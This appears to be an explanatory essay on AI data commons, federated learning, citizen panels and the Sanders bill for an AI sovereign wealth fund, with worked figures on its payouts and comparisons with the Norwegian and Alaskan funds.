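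Garrido-Merchán also argues that a group that shares only one of these resources can easily lose control of the results. If volunteers share data but have no computers, a company can train a model on the data and keep it to itself. Arrangements that combine several resources should therefore last longer. One example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that an open group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. The argument about losing control is convincing, but it is too early to know which arrangements last. Ostrom studied irrigation systems and pastures that had survived for centuries, whereas BLOOM is four years old and much better models have replaced it.

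### Who gains most from free data

Free data is worth most to companies that already have many customers. Suppose a public collection of boiler guides makes a chatbot worth ten cents more a year to each user. A company with 500 million users gains $50 million a year, while a start-up with 10,000 users gains $1,000, and neither has to help maintain the collection.

That upkeep can be expensive. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that downloads of its images and videos used 50 percent more bandwidth than in January 2024, largely because of bots collecting material for AI. Bots made about a third of page views but accounted for about two-thirds of the traffic that was most expensive to serve, because they request obscure pages that the foundation has to fetch from its central servers.

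The foundation's articles are free, but it sells companies a fast and reliable feed of them. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pay for this feed. The arrangement fits Ostrom's principle that people who take from a shared resource should also contribute to it, but it works only as long as companies find paying more convenient than scraping the articles.

A share-alike licence goes further by letting anyone use a work on condition that they release whatever they make from it on the same terms. If the condition covered AI models, a company that trained on shared data would have to share the model too. But the condition depends on copyright. If training is fair use, as Alsup held in the Anthropic case, a company doesn't need the licence and can ignore its terms. BLOOM's Responsible AI License, which Garrido-Merchán mentions as a way of turning users into contributors, mainly forbids harmful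 uses, so a company can obey it without contributing anything.

Governments can also give smaller developers computing power to train models on the data. EuroHPC, a European programme that pools public supercomputers, has offered time on them for AI training since its rules changed in 2024. Garrido-Merchán points out that officials decide who gets time on such machines, and users have little say. The largest companies can still buy far more computing power than these programmes offer.

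### Training on scans that stay in the hospital

Hospitals can't put patients' scans in an open dataset, but they can train a model together through federated learning, a method that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Each hospital starts with the same model, trains it on its own scans, and sends the changed weights, but not the scans, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the weights, weighting each hospital by its number of scans, and sends the result back for another round.

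Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans, and after training their values for one particular weight are 2, 4 and 3. The new value is

0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.2

The hospitals keep control of the scans and can agree on rules for the finished model. Patients get a vote only if their hospital gives them one. If the hospitals license the model to an insurer, the insurer can still use it to raise premiums for patients whose scans never left the hospital and for people who were never scanned.

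### Panels drawn by lot

Kasy's proposal would give those people a say. A randomly selected panel would decide what data an AI system may use and what its objective should be (the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize), and the company would have to comply.

Choosing an objective for an AI system often involves a value judgement. Suppose a hospital uses AI to check 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 show cancer. At one setting, the system misses 200 cancers and gives 1,000 healthy people a false alarm. At a more cautious setting, it misses 50 cancers and gives 8,000 false alarms. The cautious setting finds 150 more cancers but gives 7,000 more false alarms, so it is better only if finding one more cancer is worth at least 47 false alarms. Radiologists can explain what a false alarm involves, such as a second scan or a biopsy, but they have no special authority on how many false alarms finding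 one cancer is worth. A panel of ordinary people could reasonably decide that.

A randomly selected panel can include someone like Ben, who never supplied any data but whom the police detained because of other people's tattoos. It can also miss people like him, since a panel of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. Organisers can reserve seats for groups they know about, but they are unlikely to think of people with a particular tattoo.

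No major AI company appears to have accepted a panel with binding powers, but several experiments have given people an advisory role. In 2020 about 100 Londoners spent four days discussing how the health service should use patients' records, and made recommendations to the city's health authorities. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen people to advise on European AI policy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a consultation that the group held with another nonprofit, Windfall Trust, on how to share the wealth from AI.

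The experiment closest to Kasy's idea took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. It was about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules and showed less bias in tests. So the public can help set an AI model's objectives without making it useless. But Anthropic chose the questions, edited the answers and was free to ignore the result.

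Randomly selected panels seem better suited to deciding a few large questions, such as whether insurers may use a diagnostic model, than to constant supervision. Trial juries show that such panels can make binding decisions, since in some countries a jury of twelve can send a person to prison. However, a jury answers a narrow question about one case and then disbands. A panel that supervised a chatbot would have to meet again whenever the company changed it, and the people who chose its expert witnesses would have a lot of influence.

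### Half the stock of every large AI company

A sovereign wealth fund normally invests a government's surplus revenue (Schena, 2026). The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would instead start a fund with a tax that companies pay in stock. Any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares for the government to hold half of the total. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

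The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including the extra-vote shares that some founders hold, so no founder could outvote everyone else.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but companies would also have to give the fund a new share for every share they issued later, including those they gave to employees. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $20 billion by selling new shares to investors and gives the fund the same number. The company is now worth $220 billion. The fund's half is worth $110 billion and the new investors' shares $20 billion. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion, down from $100 billion. They lose $1 for every $2 the company raises, which would be a strong reason to borrow instead.

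An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and place directors on each company's board. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt the other shareholders. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. One commissioner would represent labour and another would have experience in privacy, but writers, artists and other contributors would have no reserved seat.

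The tax a company owes under the bill would not depend on the data it used, although the bill's findings repeat Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource built on humanity's knowledge. The tax would cover AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A chipmaker that had never trained a model would owe half its stock, and a company that had paid for all its training texts would owe as much as one that had scraped them. A start-up with sales of $150 million would owe nothing, even if it had scraped all its training data.

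### From $7 trillion to $1,000 each

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, bases its $7 trillion estimate on current share prices. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 per person

The payment would be annual, despite the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Paying $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and use up the fund in less than two years. The bill doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque, because Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

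It is hard to see where $350 billion a year would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its stock. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. If the other shareholders received the same dividend on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's sales in May were running at about $47 billion a year, and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

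Chipmakers and cloud companies make large profits, but fast-growing technology companies rarely pay dividends close to 5 percent of their market value. If dividends averaged 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The commission could press for higher dividends, but that would leave the companies with less money to invest.

The estimate of $7 trillion also assumes that the bill would not affect share prices. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit. If prices fell by a third, even a full 5 percent payout would come to only about $690 per person.

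### Congress and the polls

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, still listed that as the last action and Sanders as the only sponsor. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

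The idea is more popular with voters. In June, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether, in Schena's paraphrase, the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that 69 percent were in favour, or 64 percent when the question mentioned Sanders. Even when it did, 48 percent of Republicans were in favour (Verasight, 2026).

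The question, as Schena gives it, mentions neither training data nor any drawback of the plan. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate survey from earlier that month, which let people select all the AI policies they wanted from a list. Taxing AI companies to pay for a dividend came first, but only 39.9 percent chose it. People may approve of an idea when a pollster suggests it but not see it as a priority.

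CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a tougher test, in which people read short arguments for and against each policy before answering. Of 79 policies, 61 still had more supporters than opponents. Job training and similar measures did significantly better than policies on taxes or ownership. CSAIP, which develops economic policies for AI, suggests that people are less familiar with how tax and ownership policies work.

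### Other funds, other reasons

The bill's findings cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but none of the quoted passages gives training data as the reason. OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" so that people who own no shares could benefit from AI-driven growth. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (dpa-AFX, July 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving 5 percent of OpenAI's equity to an American fund. If every company covered by the bill gave 5 percent instead of half, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that would give each person about $103.

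Anthropic suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, to spread the wealth and influence how the industry behaves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mainly worried about jobs. In an essay quoted by Roll Call, he says that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support. He mentions taxes on the relevant companies, a higher tax on capital gains, and investment accounts for everyone. Musk proposed responding to unemployment caused by AI with a universal high income paid by federal cheque, which would not require a fund.

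President Trump has also talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, on the grounds that there is so much money in them. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne argued for a sovereign wealth fund in his 2024 book *The Inequality of Wealth*, starting from how few people own substantial assets.

These reasons lead to different funds. If the purpose is to replace lost wages, payments should rise with unemployment and perhaps go mainly to people who have lost work. If the purpose is to pay for humanity's knowledge, payments should be the same in a boom as in a slump, and limiting them to Americans is harder to justify.

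### Why not an ordinary tax?

Congress could raise the same money by taxing profits, capital gains or sales, without deciding who owns a language. Supporters of taking stock instead usually answer that AI companies have high share prices and, in many cases, no profits to tax. Stock would also give the public a share of future gains without anyone having to predict their size. Fortune doubts that a stake in loss-making companies counts as a wealth fund, but concedes that Sanders's plan would at least collect the shares early.

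But an unprofitable company is no more likely to pay dividends than taxes. A tax on the profitable companies would be a more reliable way to send people money soon. Congress can also give the public a share of profits that may arrive in 2035 by taxing them then, provided that the companies have not become too powerful to tax.

Unlike a tax, stock would give the public votes. Roll Call reports that Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Regulation could also provide that, and it would cover companies too small to owe the tax. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, notes that the bill would override the boards and shareholder votes that normally control the issue of new stock. Any compulsory transfer of stock would have to do this, but it makes a lawsuit over property rights very likely.

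### Owner and regulator

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven argues that a government with a stake in AI companies can't regulate them neutrally, since it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them. Voters would have a conflict of interest too. If a new safety rule lowered AI share prices by 10 percent, the annual payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $103 per person. Companies that opposed the rule could advertise that figure.

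Governments already face a milder version of this conflict, because they tax profits and so lose money whenever a regulation reduces those profits. Some also own companies that they regulate. Norway, for example, owns two-thirds of Equinor, its largest oil company. Unlike an ordinary investor, the commission would have instructions to promote public safety.

A smaller stake might make the conflict worse. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may see a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. A gift of 5 percent would give every citizen a reason to want high share prices but almost no power over the companies. Half the votes would at least let the public act as an owner.

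Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but the bill could make that difficult. To protect competition, it forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of rival companies. Voting for the same delay to new models at all of them might break this rule, while delaying models at only one company would let the others move ahead.

The bill also bans using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still rescue one with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if millions of people relied on an annual cheque.

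### A novelist's thousand dollars

Under the Sanders plan, a novelist would receive the same payment as everyone else, no matter how many models were trained on her book. She would have no right to withdraw the book and no more influence over the commission than any other citizen.

A supporter can reply that the fund isn't meant to pay damages. Equal payments suit the part of a model's value that came from a shared language and millions of untraceable posts, and they would reach the patient and the plumber, whom copyright schemes mostly miss. The bill's summary lists no change to copyright law, so the novelist would keep her rights and could still sue after taking her thousand dollars.

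However, the public would own half of the company she was suing. A settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion would reduce the value of the fund's stake by up to $750 million, or about $2.20 per American. A rule requiring permission for all training could cost the fund much more. Legislators who had promised voters a dividend would then have a reason to oppose the rights of the people whose work was supposed to justify the dividend.

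### Norway and Alaska as models

Norway and Alaska already controlled their oil when they set up their funds, and they also run them differently from the one Sanders proposes. Norway's fund invests abroad in thousands of companies across many industries, and may not hold more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any of them. The Norwegian government aims to spend an average of about 3 percent of the fund a year through the ordinary budget, and does not send people cheques.

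Alaska sends cheques, and their size varies a lot. The bill's findings list payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Yet Alaska's fund holds a wide range of investments, and the state bases its withdrawal limit on a five-year average, which limits the effect of one bad year. The AI fund would use a one-year average and hold shares in only one industry. If a slump hit AI companies and their employees together, the payments would shrink just when more people needed them.

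Norway and Alaska reduced this risk by turning oil money into shares in other industries. If the law let the AI fund sell stock, it could do the same and pay a steadier dividend. But it would lose votes with every share it sold, leaving the public with less say over AI.
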